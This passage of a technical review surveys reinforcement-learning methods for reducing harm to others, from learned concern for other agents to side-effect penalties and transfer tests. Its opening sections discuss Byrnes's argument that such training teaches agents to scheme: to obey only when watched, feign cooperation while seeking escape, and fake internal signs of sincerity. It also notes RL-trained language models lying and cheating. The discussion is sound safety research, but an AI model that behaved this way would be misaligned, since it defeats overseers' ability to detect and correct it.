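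In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that this problem affects nearly all of reinforcement learning. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking. Under such a function, a penalty for stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing. Because no overseer catches everything, training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", so Byrnes expects the agent to end up with the first motive. He is mainly concerned with future AI that learns and plans as powerfully as a human brain, and he predicts that it would pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control.

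Byrnes argues that punishing an agent for taking bait, a staged opportunity to misbehave, won't necessarily make it dislike misbehaving. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times. If a riot leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will leave, because he has learned which escapes fail but still wants to be free. Byrnes recommends using bait to check on an AI but not as the main way to shape its motives.

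Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless you can break them undetected", so an agent should learn it first. Byrnes replies that agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. This is a fair answer if the agent has often profited from undetected violations, but a weaker one if they are rare or hard to predict, because the agent then has little evidence for learning the exception.

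In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader he thanks as Rohin argued that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Rohin also pointed out that designers reward actions over a limited period, so a scheme has to earn reward within that period for training to reinforce it. He thought Byrnes's argument supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Byrnes conceded that AI assistants might keep an agent from going far wrong, and revised the post. But he maintained that the agent would still want to break the rules if it were sure of getting away with it, and that capable planners can look far beyond their own training, as his ten-year-old son does with a 30-year career plan.

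Another commenter proposed a reward function that estimates its own uncertainty and scores unfamiliar situations pessimistically. The agent would then have a reason to investigate a strange plan cautiously before trying it. This would help with harms in situations the reward function flags as unfamiliar, but less with an injury hidden behind the sofa when the camera images look normal.

Byrnes's argument is strongest when the agent can influence or predict whether harm will be detected. In the cat study, the simulator registered every collision, so the robot could avoid the penalty only by avoiding the harm. Byrnes notes that some language models trained with reinforcement learning have lied and cheated, though he does not think they scheme in the way he predicts yet.

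Learned concern might not escape the problem. A third commenter observed that an agent could also learn to fool a reward function based on its thoughts by faking the internal signs of sincerity, and Byrnes partly agreed. An agent that estimates how the cat is doing could learn to keep the estimate high instead of keeping the cat well. For example, a cat outside the trained Empathic DQN robot's view does not affect what the robot does.

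## How do agents learn concern for others?

A robot can give weight to a cat's welfare only if it can estimate how the cat is faring. Empathic DQN bases this estimate on the robot's own experience, by valuing the cat's situation as if the robot were in it. Researchers have tried four other methods: giving the agent the estimate directly, inferring it from the other's behavior, translating the other's situation into one the agent knows, and linking the agent's bodily state to its partner's. None of the studies of these four methods used a harm penalty as a baseline, so they can show the effects of learned concern but not whether a penalty would have worked as well.

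### Giving the agent other people's values

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent several value functions, each with a probability. These may belong to different people, or they may be different guesses about one person. The agent works alone until it finishes its task, and then the others start using the same space, roughly as when a household robot works while the residents are out.

The agent earns its ordinary reward until the last step, when it also gets credit for the state in which it leaves things:

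last reward = α₁·(task reward) + γ·α₂·F

The two α's are the caring coefficients. Ignoring discounting, they correspond to a selfishness weight of β = α₁/(α₁ + α₂), so equal coefficients give β = 0.5. F, the score for the final state, can be the expected value, the worst case or no negative change. The expected value is the average of the functions, weighted by probability, and the worst case is the lowest of them. No negative change is an average in which each function is capped at its value for the starting state.

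Suppose the robot can leave a shared water bowl in one of three places, and the cat and the dog are equally likely to be the next to drink. With invented values, each score favours a different place:

| Where the bowl ends up | Value to cat | Value to dog | Expected value | Worst case | No negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Beside the cat's bed | 12 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
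| Halfway between them | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same split in a gridworld where six agents share a doll. With the expected-value score, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case score, it left the doll where the furthest agent's walk would be as short as possible. With the no-negative-change score, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

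Since the credit arrives only at the end, an agent that expects a bad score has a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that with the expected-value score the best policy does finish, if every step has a negative reward, later rewards are not discounted and finishing is always possible. Their own agents lost a point per step. The robot in the cat's room earns a point per step, so it would not meet the first condition.

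### The kitchen and the craft world

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues compared the expected-value score with two baselines in a simulated kitchen. One baseline agent had only its task reward. The other baseline scored the final state by how well the agent itself could do the next cook's job, a method adapted from Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks. Each cell below gives the agent's extra steps, then the next cook's.

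| | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Agent's own abilities | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next cook's values | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the agent with only a task reward left the fridge open, which ruined the remaining ingredients. Both considerate agents closed it, and in the cookie test both turned the oven on in advance, which saved the next cook two steps. They behaved differently when the next cook was unlike the agent. In the peanut test, the agent would only need the kitchen wiped, which takes one step, but the next cook has an allergy and needs it disinfected, which takes two. In the salt test, the next cook is shorter and needs an extra step to reach the top shelf.

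These results support the complaint that impact penalties measure the agent's options instead of other people's. But in nearly all their tests, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made the agent certain of the next cook's value function, so it knew about the allergy from the start. A designer with the same knowledge could have written a penalty for leaving the kitchen without disinfecting it.

The craft world, a gridworld modelled on the game Minecraft, tests how behaviour changes with the caring coefficient α₂. Two agents each have to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. They lose a point for every action. In one version, the second agent enters after the first has left. With α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make its box. With α₂ slightly above 0, the first agent returns the key. At higher values, it also carries extra wood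 and a hammer to the factory, and leaves the key near the door where the second agent will enter. The two agents' total reward peaks at an intermediate value of α₂. Beyond that, the first agent makes large sacrifices for small benefits to the second.

In the other version, both agents work at the same time, and the second follows fixed rules. The first agent receives a share of the second's rewards at every step, with α₁ set to 1.

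| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and leaves the second 90 points better off, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first 8 points worse off and the second 8 points better off. Most of the 90 points come from the 100-point penalty the experimenters set for the second agent if it fails to make its box. With a penalty of 20, the first agent would have kept the key at any α₂ below 0.1.

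In a simpler variant, the designer supplies only the states from which each of the others could start its own task, and the agent gets credit for the share of the others who can still start. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried this in a building where five others might later need a mail-room key. Two of the five could reach the nearest place to leave it, four could reach a room farther away, and all five could reach a distant common area. The agent chose the nearest place when the weight on this credit, α₂, was 1, the farther room when it was 5, and the common area when it was 25. At α₂ = 5, leaving the key where four could reach it instead of two added 2 points, so the agent would walk up to two extra steps to do so.

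Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest getting a realistic set of values by watching people, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they do not try to solve this problem. They warn that a policy based on the wrong values may look considerate when it isn't.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Watching the other agent is the basis of the sympathy framework, which Senadeera and colleagues published in 2022. It uses inverse reinforcement learning in four steps:

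1. A neural network learns to predict the other agent's actions. It gives a higher number to an action the other is more likely to take, and the method treats these numbers as the other's Q-values.
2. The program works backwards from them to rewards. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the reward is Q(state, action) − γ·max Q(next state).
3. The program explains these rewards as a sum of weights on a short list of events, such as eating a pellet. It then rescales the weights so that their sizes add up to the same total as the learning agent's own.
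4. The learning agent trains on β·(own reward) + (1 − β)·(other's inferred reward).

Unlike Empathic DQN, the framework also applies the weighting at every later step, so the agent's plans account for harm it would do later.

The selfishness weight changes from one action to the next:

β = 1/(1 + e^(−k·ρ))

ρ = (other's value after the action − own value after the action) / (largest such gap, in size, that any available action would produce)

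Suppose the robot has three possible moves, which would leave the cat's value 40 above the robot's, 10 above it or 20 below it. Then ρ is 1, 0.25 or −0.5, and with k = 1, β is 0.73, 0.56 or 0.38. The robot gives more weight to whichever of them, itself or the cat, the move would leave worse off. Senadeera and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent would not, for example, let a predator eat it because the predator would benefit so much.

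One problem with this rule is that it can lead a robot to discount harm it causes. A robot with a nearly flat battery, next to a contented cat, would give most of the weight to its own well-being. It would then give little weight to a minor harm it did to the cat, as long as the cat was still better off than the robot.

The setting k determines how sharply β responds to differences between the two agents. At k = 0, β is always 0.5. With a very large k, β jumps between 0 and 1 at the slightest difference. Senadeera and colleagues recommend k = 1 as a rule of thumb.

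### What Pac-Man learned about the ghost

In the Pac-Man test, a ghost chases Pac-Man 80% of the time and moves at random otherwise. The table shows what each event is worth to Pac-Man and what the program inferred it was worth to the ghost.

| Event | Pac-Man's reward | Ghost's inferred reward, smallest maze | Ghost's inferred reward, next maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man eats a pellet | 10 | −29 | −17 |
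| Pac-Man wins | 100 | −14 | −17 |
| Pac-Man harms the ghost | 50 | −290 | −150 |
| The ghost kills Pac-Man | −500 | 28 | 75 |
| A step passes | −1 | −257 | −224 |

Nobody told the agent that harming the ghost was bad for it. In the smallest maze, the average β for actions that harmed the ghost was 0.27, which turns the 50-point bonus into

0.27·50 + 0.73·(−290) ≈ −198

A designer would have needed to set a harm penalty of about 248 to get the same result. For actions that led to Pac-Man's death, β was 0.86, so Pac-Man's own loss had the most weight.

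However, the inferred rewards are a poor guide to how the ghost fares. An ordinary step appears almost as bad for it as being harmed, and worse in the larger maze. Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning. If a ghost hurries after Pac-Man, for example, its reward function may penalise each step or reward catching him.

The β of 0.86 is also puzzling. If the agent predicts the results of its actions accurately, ρ stays between −1 and 1, so with k = 1, β can't rise above 0.73. Reaching 0.86 requires a ρ of about 1.8, so the network that predicts the next state was probably inaccurate when Pac-Man was about to die. Here the error made Pac-Man more careful of his own life, but a similar error before a harmful move could make him too selfish.

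Senadeera and colleagues compared the varying weight with constant weights in Pac-Man and found that only some of the constant weights worked well. The varying weight compared less favourably in two gridworlds, where each agent collects its own pellets and only the learning agent can open a door, but loses 1 point for doing so. With some constant weights, the learning agent opened the door more often than it did under the sympathy framework, but finished its own task less often.

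In the gridworld where the other agent was shut in, the program inferred that opening the door was worth 10.8 to that agent. In the other gridworld, where only one of the agent's pellets lay behind the door, the inferred value was −2.3. The learning agent still opened the door fairly often, because the program had correctly inferred that the other agent liked its pellets. Help whose benefit comes later is evidently harder to recognise from behaviour.

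The designer still has to write the list of events. This list is easier to get right than the one a harm penalty requires, because it includes anything that might matter to the other, good or bad, and the program works out which is which. But an event that nobody listed gets no weight of its own. If the list left out being shut in a cupboard, the robot could see the cat scratching at the door but could not record the cause. Senadeera and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe everything the other does, and that it can complete its own task without harming the other.

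### Translating the other's situation

Agents with different goals may behave similarly, such as a robot looking for its charger and a cat looking for its bowl. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera and colleagues use such similarities to estimate how another agent values its situation. Their own example is someone who loves chocolate and hates liquorice, and who understands another person's pleasure in liquorice by imagining it as chocolate.

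The method adds an "imagination network", which takes in the situation as the other agent sees it and outputs an altered version meant to make the learning agent act as the other agent did. If the cat walks left towards its bowl, the network might replace the bowl with a charger, because the robot would then walk left too. The program feeds the altered version into a copy of the robot's Q-network and treats the result as the situation's value to the cat. Empathic DQN only swaps the agents' positions, so it would evaluate the robot in front of a bowl of cat food and assign the cat's situation a low value.

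Training the imagination network means reducing two errors at once:

error = (1 − δ)·(mismatch with the other's action) + δ·(change to the situation)

The second term discourages needless changes, so the network leaves features such as walls as they are. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. As δ approaches 1, the network alters nothing, and the agent treats the other's goals as identical to its own.

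Senadeera and colleagues replaced the sympathy framework's original model of the other agent with this estimate and tested the result in two adversarial games. If the other agent harms the learning agent, the learning agent loses 50 points and the game ends. If the learning agent presses a button, it can harm the other for a while instead, and earns 10 points for doing so. In the first game, both agents also collect pellets. In the second, the other agent's only goal is to do harm. They tried one network that translates the view square by square and another that translates the whole picture, with a handwritten translation as a benchmark. Each cell gives the rate at which the learning agent harmed the other, then the rate at which it won.

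| Agent | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.29, 0.73 |
| Original sympathy framework | 0.45, 0.26 | 0.12, 0.31 |
| EMOTE, square by square | 0.24, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.44 |
| EMOTE, whole picture | 0.17, 0.41 | 0.12, 0.47 |
| Hand-written translation | 0.10, 0.34 | 0.03, 0.33 |

In the first game, the original sympathy framework did not learn that the other agent disliked being harmed, and it did almost as much harm as the selfish agent. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this failure to the rescaling step. The program gave large negative weights to taking a step and pressing the button, which left the other events with too little weight. The method had worked in Pac-Man but failed in this fairly similar game, with no warning to the designer.

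EMOTE did less harm than the original framework in the first game and about as much in the second, and it won more often in both. The margins of error reach 0.15 either way, so the small differences mean little. In the second game, every considerate agent won far less often than the selfish one. The hand-written translation did the least harm in both games, which suggests that the learned translation still lost something.

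The altered situations are pictures, so people can inspect them. The networks usually changed the other agent's pellets to the learning agent's own colour. They also tended to reverse the button, so that when the learning agent had the power to do harm, the altered picture showed it as powerless. The other agent was then in the same position as the learning agent had been before it pressed the button.

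In another game, this one with two other agents, EMOTE took fewer of their pellets than a selfish agent did, but one existing inverse reinforcement learning method did about as well as EMOTE's square-by-square version.

### When the analogy breaks down

EMOTE depends on the two agents being analogous. Senadeera and colleagues call two agents analogous if, for everything one values, there is something the other values to a similar degree. Opposing footballers are a good example, since each values scoring about as much as the other does. Senadeera and colleagues name two situations in which the analogy fails.

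A learning agent can have trouble understanding another agent whose goals are richer than its own. A vacuum cleaner that values only dust and battery charge cannot represent a cat's wish for company, so its model of the cat will be crude. Trouble can also arise when the two agents' goals have little in common, for example when one collects objects and the other explores. The network may then find no altered situation that explains the other agent's behavior.

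EMOTE also assumes that the agents have the same possible actions and represent their situations in the same way, so it suits two robots of the same make better than a robot and a cat. The learning agent needs access to the other agent's observations, and the current design requires another network for each additional neighbour.

The size of the rewards an agent infers for another deserves particular caution, because it depends on the assumption that both agents care equally about corresponding things. Senadeera and colleagues consider it an advantage that these inferred rewards are about as large as the agent's own, since this makes the two easy to combine. But a cat might mind a broken leg a hundred times as much as a robot minds a broken wheel, and still limp away just as the robot would. The network would then assign about the same reward to both injuries.

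### Observing distress and sharing it

An agent can know how another agent is faring without having a reason to help it. To separate knowledge from motivation, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained agents that could observe a partner's distress, share it, or both (*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*).

Their agents have simulated bodies and learn to regulate themselves, as an animal does when it eats to keep up its energy. This self-regulation is called homeostasis. Each agent has a drive, a number that grows as its energy moves away from a healthy level, and its reward is proportional to the fall in its drive from one step to the next. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

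| Version | Can observe the partner's energy | Drive it tries to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | own |
| Cognitive | yes | own |
| Affective | no | own + 0.5·partner's |
| Full | yes | own + 0.5·partner's |

The simplest environment is modeled on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. The Possessor has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless that agent gets food. The trial ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

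Possessors with the None and Cognitive versions rarely passed food, and their trials stayed short. Those with the Affective and Full versions kept both agents alive. The Affective Possessor could not observe when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food very often. The Full Possessor passed it mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

A calculation from their settings shows why observing was not enough. An agent's drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. If a well-fed Possessor passes its food, it runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry, an expected loss of about 0.29. It gains nothing in return unless its drive is coupled to the Partner's, in which case feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Possessor's drive by 1.47, half of the 2.94 fall in the Partner's drive. Over a single step, passing the food is worthwhile if the weight on the Partner's drive is above 0.1.

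The uncoupled Possessor let the Partner starve even though that ended its own trial as well. This is consistent with its reward, which it earns only for changes in its drive. Without discounting, these rewards add up to its drive at the start minus its drive at the end, so a well-fed Possessor loses nothing when the trial stops.

The result was the same in two larger environments. In a row of five squares, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a Partner stuck at the other. In an open field, both agents could move, but an accident occasionally left one of them too weak to move until the other brought it food. In both environments, agents with the Affective version learned to help, while those with the None and Cognitive versions did not. In the row of squares, however, the Affective agents fed the Partner whether it was hungry or not, so its energy varied widely.

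This result agrees with Balogh's theorem about an agent that can observe thirst but whose objective does not depend on it. Harm penalties also make an agent's objective depend on the other agent, so a fixed penalty whenever the Partner starved might have taught the Possessor to share, but Yoshida and Man did not test this. Their agents also could not attack each other, so the experiments cover neglect but not injury.

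### Reading the partner's expression

In the experiments so far, the simulator gave the agents the Partner's exact energy, either as an observation or through the coupling. Yoshida and Man then replaced this with an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed network produces from an agent's energy. The Possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expression, and applied the same decoder to the Partner's expression. The next table gives the average number of steps the pair survived in the row of squares. Where there are two figures, the Possessor received the Partner's raw expression in one test and the decoded energy in the other.

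| Version | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356, 342 | 368, 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625, 2,812 | 1,125, 1,182 |

The Cognitive Possessor did not share even when the expression was perfectly readable. Training the decoder helped the other versions, although the margins overlap for the Affective one (±558 steps with training and ±795 without). Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to work at all and say the result needs further study.

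The decoder works because both agents produce expressions in the same way. Like Empathic DQN, the method uses the agent's own body as a guide to the other's. A robot that had learned what its own warning lights mean could not use that knowledge to interpret a cat's flattened ears.

### Is a weight easier to set than a penalty?

With all four methods, the designer does not have to decide which events are harms but must still decide whose harms count. The designer has to specify in the code which parts of the environment are agents with interests, and the sympathy framework allows only one such agent. The learner will not develop concern for any being the designer leaves out, such as a neighbour's dog.

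The designer must also choose a weight, which was easy in the craft world because any α₂ between 0.011 and 1 led the first agent to return the key and to use it before the second agent did. A penalty for leaving with the key would also have been easy to set, since any value above 1 point would have worked. The advantage of a weight is that it also covers other decisions, such as where to leave the key. A designer using penalties would have to think of each decision and set a penalty for it.

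Using one weight for everything is also risky. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' gridworlds, the shortest way to the exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. At α₂ = 0 the agent crosses the garden, and at α₂ = 1 it goes around. At α₂ = 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps out a third agent, which then has to go the long way too. The fence becomes worthwhile when α₂ is a little above 2.5. A designer who raised the weight to be safe would therefore get an agent that restricts where others can go. A penalty that applied only to the agent's own steps through the garden would not have this effect, however large it was.

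A weight's effect also depends on units unless the two agents' values share a scale. If the craft-world designer multiplied the first agent's rewards by ten but not the second agent's, the threshold for returning the key would rise from 0.011 to 0.11. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents' rewards may differ greatly in scale and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to find. The sympathy framework's rescaling is a rough correction with side effects. The sizes of Pac-Man's own rewards add up to 661. If a designer raised the bonus for winning from 100 to 1,000, that total would rise to 1,561, and every inferred reward for the ghost would become about 2.4 times as large, although nothing about the ghost had changed.

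Senadeera and colleagues argue that k is easier to set than a constant β. In Pac-Man, changing k made little difference as long as it was above zero. But in the gridworlds with the door, a higher k made the agent open the door more often and finish its own task less often, which is the same tradeoff a designer makes when choosing β directly. Yoshida and Man used a weight of 0.5 in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much the choice of weight matters.

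The sign of the weight matters as well as its size. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that someone could use a negative caring coefficient to make an agent deliberately reduce others' wellbeing. This would reward the agent for anything that made the others worse off, whereas a harm penalty with the wrong sign would reward it only for the harms listed in the penalty.

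## Does cautious behaviour carry over to other environments?

A penalty or a weight that works in one environment may fail in another. Researchers have mostly studied this by training a new agent in each environment, which shows whether the training method works there. To test whether a trained agent's behaviour carries over, a few have moved the agent to a new environment without retraining it. They have done this with agents trained with penalties or limits on harm, but such tests are hard to find for agents with learned concern for others.

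### Six rooms with vats

Tong and colleagues based their gridworlds on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who fell in. The agent earns 1.00 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 at every step, so it does best by taking the shortest route. It also has a smash action that breaks every vat next to it at once. If it steps into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends. Broken vats and trapped people do not affect the task reward.

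The agent calculates a side-effect penalty and an empathy bonus from 30 imagined tasks. Each imagined task takes place in the same room but has random rewards between 0 and 1, much like the extra goals that Turner and colleagues used. The agent never pursues these tasks, but as it moves around it learns Q-values for all of them. At each step it compares its action with doing nothing:

side-effect penalty = average of max(0, Q(doing nothing) − Q(action))

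empathy bonus = average of (Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)), seen from the other's position

Breaking a vat permanently closes off some options, which lowers some of the Q-values, but being trapped closes off far more. The Q-values reflect this difference because the agent falls into vats itself during training, especially in the first 500 of its 10,000 episodes, when all its moves are random. Unlike Empathic DQN, the method does not assume that the trapped person has the same goal as the agent, because the imagined tasks are unrelated to the agent's real one.

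With a and b as the weights on the penalty and the bonus, the agent trains on

total reward = (task reward − a·penalty + b·bonus) / ((a + b)/2)

Tong and colleagues tried weights between 1 and 20 but do not state which ones produced their main results. When the two weights, a and b, are equal, the formula simplifies to (task reward)/a − penalty + bonus, so raising both shrinks the task reward and leaves the other two terms unchanged. At a = b = 20, reaching the goal is worth only 0.05. The agent behaved nearly the same under most settings, but with both weights at 1 it was more likely to smash empty vats for a shortcut.

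### The penalty without the bonus

Tong and colleagues trained agents with and without each of the two terms. Each cell below shows the share of vats left intact, followed by the share of people rescued.

| Room | Task reward only | Penalty added | Bonus added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Basic, person trapped | 1.3%, 98.7% | 99.7%, 0.3% | 0.0%, 100% | 0.2%, 99.8% |
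| Person trapped off the route | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.2%, 99.8% |
| C-shaped, nobody trapped | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |
| C-shaped, person trapped | 50.2%, 0.3% | 73.3%, 0.2% | 49.8%, 99.8% | 50.2%, 99.5% |
| Rescue needs a detour | 97.3%, 3.5% | 100%, 0% | 56.1%, 100% | 51.9%, 99.7% |

In the basic room with a trapped person, the agent with only a task reward almost always rescued the person by accident, because the vat stood in its way. With the side-effect penalty, the agent walked around the vat and left the person inside. Adding the empathy bonus restored the rescues.

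This was an impact penalty that the agent computed, not a hand-written harm penalty. A hand-written penalty for broken vats would probably have had the same effect if its designer had forgotten to exempt occupied ones.

The bonus also did little to protect vats when the room was empty. It counts other people's options, so with nobody there the agent smashed about as many vats as it did with only its task reward: nearly all of them in the basic room and about half in the C-shaped one. In the rooms with people, adding the penalty to the bonus made almost no difference, and in the detour room slightly more vats survived without the penalty.

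The full method was less reliable in the C-shaped room with nobody trapped, where it still broke a third of the vats. The plain agent left 49.9% intact, which suggests that the room held two vats and that this agent broke one each time. If so, the full method's 66.6% could mean that it also broke one vat in four of six training runs and none in the other two. Tong and colleagues used six runs for their training curves but do not report the runs separately.

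Tong and colleagues also compared the full method with a plain DQN and Empathic DQN. Empathic DQN rescued people mainly when they lay near its path. It did well in the C-shaped room, where the plain DQN rescued almost nobody, so its concern for the trapped person did affect its behaviour. But it did poorly in the two rooms where a rescue required a detour. They do not report its selfishness weight, and a lower one might have led it further off its path.

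The study could easily have included a baseline agent with hard-coded harm penalties. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, ten extra steps lose the agent less than 0.2 points, so a penalty of 0.2 for breaking an empty vat would justify a detour of that length. A second penalty could have covered leaving someone trapped. Without this baseline, the study shows that the combined method beat Empathic DQN in these rooms, but not that it beats a short list of hard-coded penalties.

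Tong and colleagues tested each agent in the same room where it was trained. Their results therefore support the method when it is used to train agents separately in each of six small rooms built from the same parts. They do not show how an agent trained in the basic room would behave in the detour room.

### One penalty in many tasks

Retraining can also show whether a single way of penalising harm works in many environments. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots from scratch on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The robots incurred costs for things like touching hazards, exceeding a speed limit or putting the wrong leg on the ground, so nobody else could get hurt. They called a robot safe if its cost stayed below 25 per episode.

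| Level | Safe with task reward only | Safe with the cost subtracted from the reward | Safe with a self-adjusting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 8 tasks | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The fixed penalty worked about as well as the self-adjusting penalty on the easiest level but fell far behind on the harder ones. The break-even condition predicts this, because the harder levels change how much the robot gains by ignoring the hazards, while the fixed penalty stays the same. The test was somewhat unfair to the fixed penalty, since only the self-adjusting method was trained to meet the limit of 25. The self-adjusting method also gave up reward to stay safe. It had the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 cases, and the fixed penalty did in one.

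### Does a better agent cause fewer side effects?

If skill alone made agents careful, their caution might carry over to any environment where their skill did. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) looked at this in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, using SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on the Game of Life, where cells on a board live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent must create living cells on marked squares and then reach an exit. The board also starts with green cells, which the task reward doesn't count, and none of the agents received a penalty for disturbing them.

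To score the side effects, a program runs the board for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes and compares where the green cells are with where they would have been without the agent. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing, and a score of 1 means it destroyed every green cell. The score can exceed 1 if the agent makes extra green cells grow.

Burden and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on a random mix of 13 difficulty settings and tested each agent on 13,000 boards generated from the same settings.

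| Agent | Boards passed | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 9.7% | 0.688 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.229 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 |

More training made DQN about seven times as likely to pass but hardly changed its side effects. The agent with the lowest score passed fewer than one board in 20. Scores also varied from board to board, with a standard deviation larger than the average for every trained agent, so the small differences between agents mean little.

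The PPO agents' results show a clearer pattern when episodes are grouped by reward. Side effects increased as reward rose from zero to about 40% of the maximum, then declined, and were very low at full reward. Burden and colleagues suspect that the middle range contains the boards that the agent had only partly learned to handle. If they are right, a trained agent could do the most damage in an environment that it can only partly handle, which is often the situation when it is moved to a new one.

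They also conclude that the size and complexity of the board matter. A roomy board with many green cells is easier to cross without damage than a cramped one, where the agent's targets and the cells it should leave alone are close together. But they used only two board sizes, 10 by 10 and 15 by 15, and the small boards could have no green cells. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of crowding.

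### Reusing a harm signal

A designer can move the part of the system that recognises harm to a new environment, rather than the agent itself, and train a new agent around it. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of this, using 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the harmful events, with a severity from 1 to 3. This gives some idea of how much work it takes to list harms thoroughly.

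As a learned alternative to these annotations, Hendrycks and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge short descriptions of everyday behaviour, to rate each action the agent was considering. The model had not been trained on harms in the games. A new agent then learned each game by Q-learning.

They used both signals in two ways. The first subtracted 10 from the Q-value of any action the signal flagged, which in practice vetoed the action. The second applied a harm penalty of 0.5. The table gives the total severity of the harm the agent did to others per episode. For an agent with neither, the total was 3.13.

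| | Learned signal | Hand annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.26 |

None of this made much difference to the agents' progress, which was slight in every case, at around 3.6% of the available score.

Used as a veto, the learned signal reduced harm by 39%, while the annotations reduced it by 96%. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 64%, which doesn't match its own results.) The model's accuracy was only 63.4% on a set of hard moral questions. But the same signal reduced harm in 22 of the 25 games without anyone adapting it to them, whereas the annotations would be useless in any other game.

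The results also suggest that information about harm doesn't prevent it if the penalty is too small. When both methods used the annotations, the penalty left nearly ten times as much harm as the veto. Hendrycks and colleagues tried only one size of penalty. Some of the games award points for harmful acts, and in walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

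RoBERTa judged actions rather than how others were faring, so this was not quite learned concern. Another version came closer by estimating how pleasant the resulting situation would be. It allowed more harm overall (2.44) than the veto based on moral judgements, but less of the most severe harm (0.040 per episode, compared with 0.054).

### Moving a trained agent

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether the effect of a hand-written penalty carries over to new environments. Their agents crossed a five-by-five grid with one goal, worth 1 point, and one square of lava, which ended the episode with a penalty of 1. After training on a set of layouts, the agents faced new ones without any further learning.

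A plain DQN still walked into the lava on some of the new layouts, even after training on 1,000 others. The lava hurt only the agent, but a penalty for hurting a cat would reach the network in the same way.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the number of accidents in two ways. They averaged the Q-values of nine separately trained networks, because the other eight often offset a mistake by one. They also trained another network to recognise moves that lead straight into lava. During the test, this network checked the agent's preferred move and, if it classified the move as dangerous, checked the next best. With more than 100 training layouts, the agent with this check solved fewer of the new layouts than the plain DQN, possibly because the check blocked too many safe moves.

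Averaging several agents gave little improvement in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the fatal move comes several steps before the accident. Once the agent is in the air, no later action can save it. Harm to others is often delayed in the same way. If someone leaves the front door open, for example, the cat may wander out an hour later.

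### When skill carries over but caution doesn't

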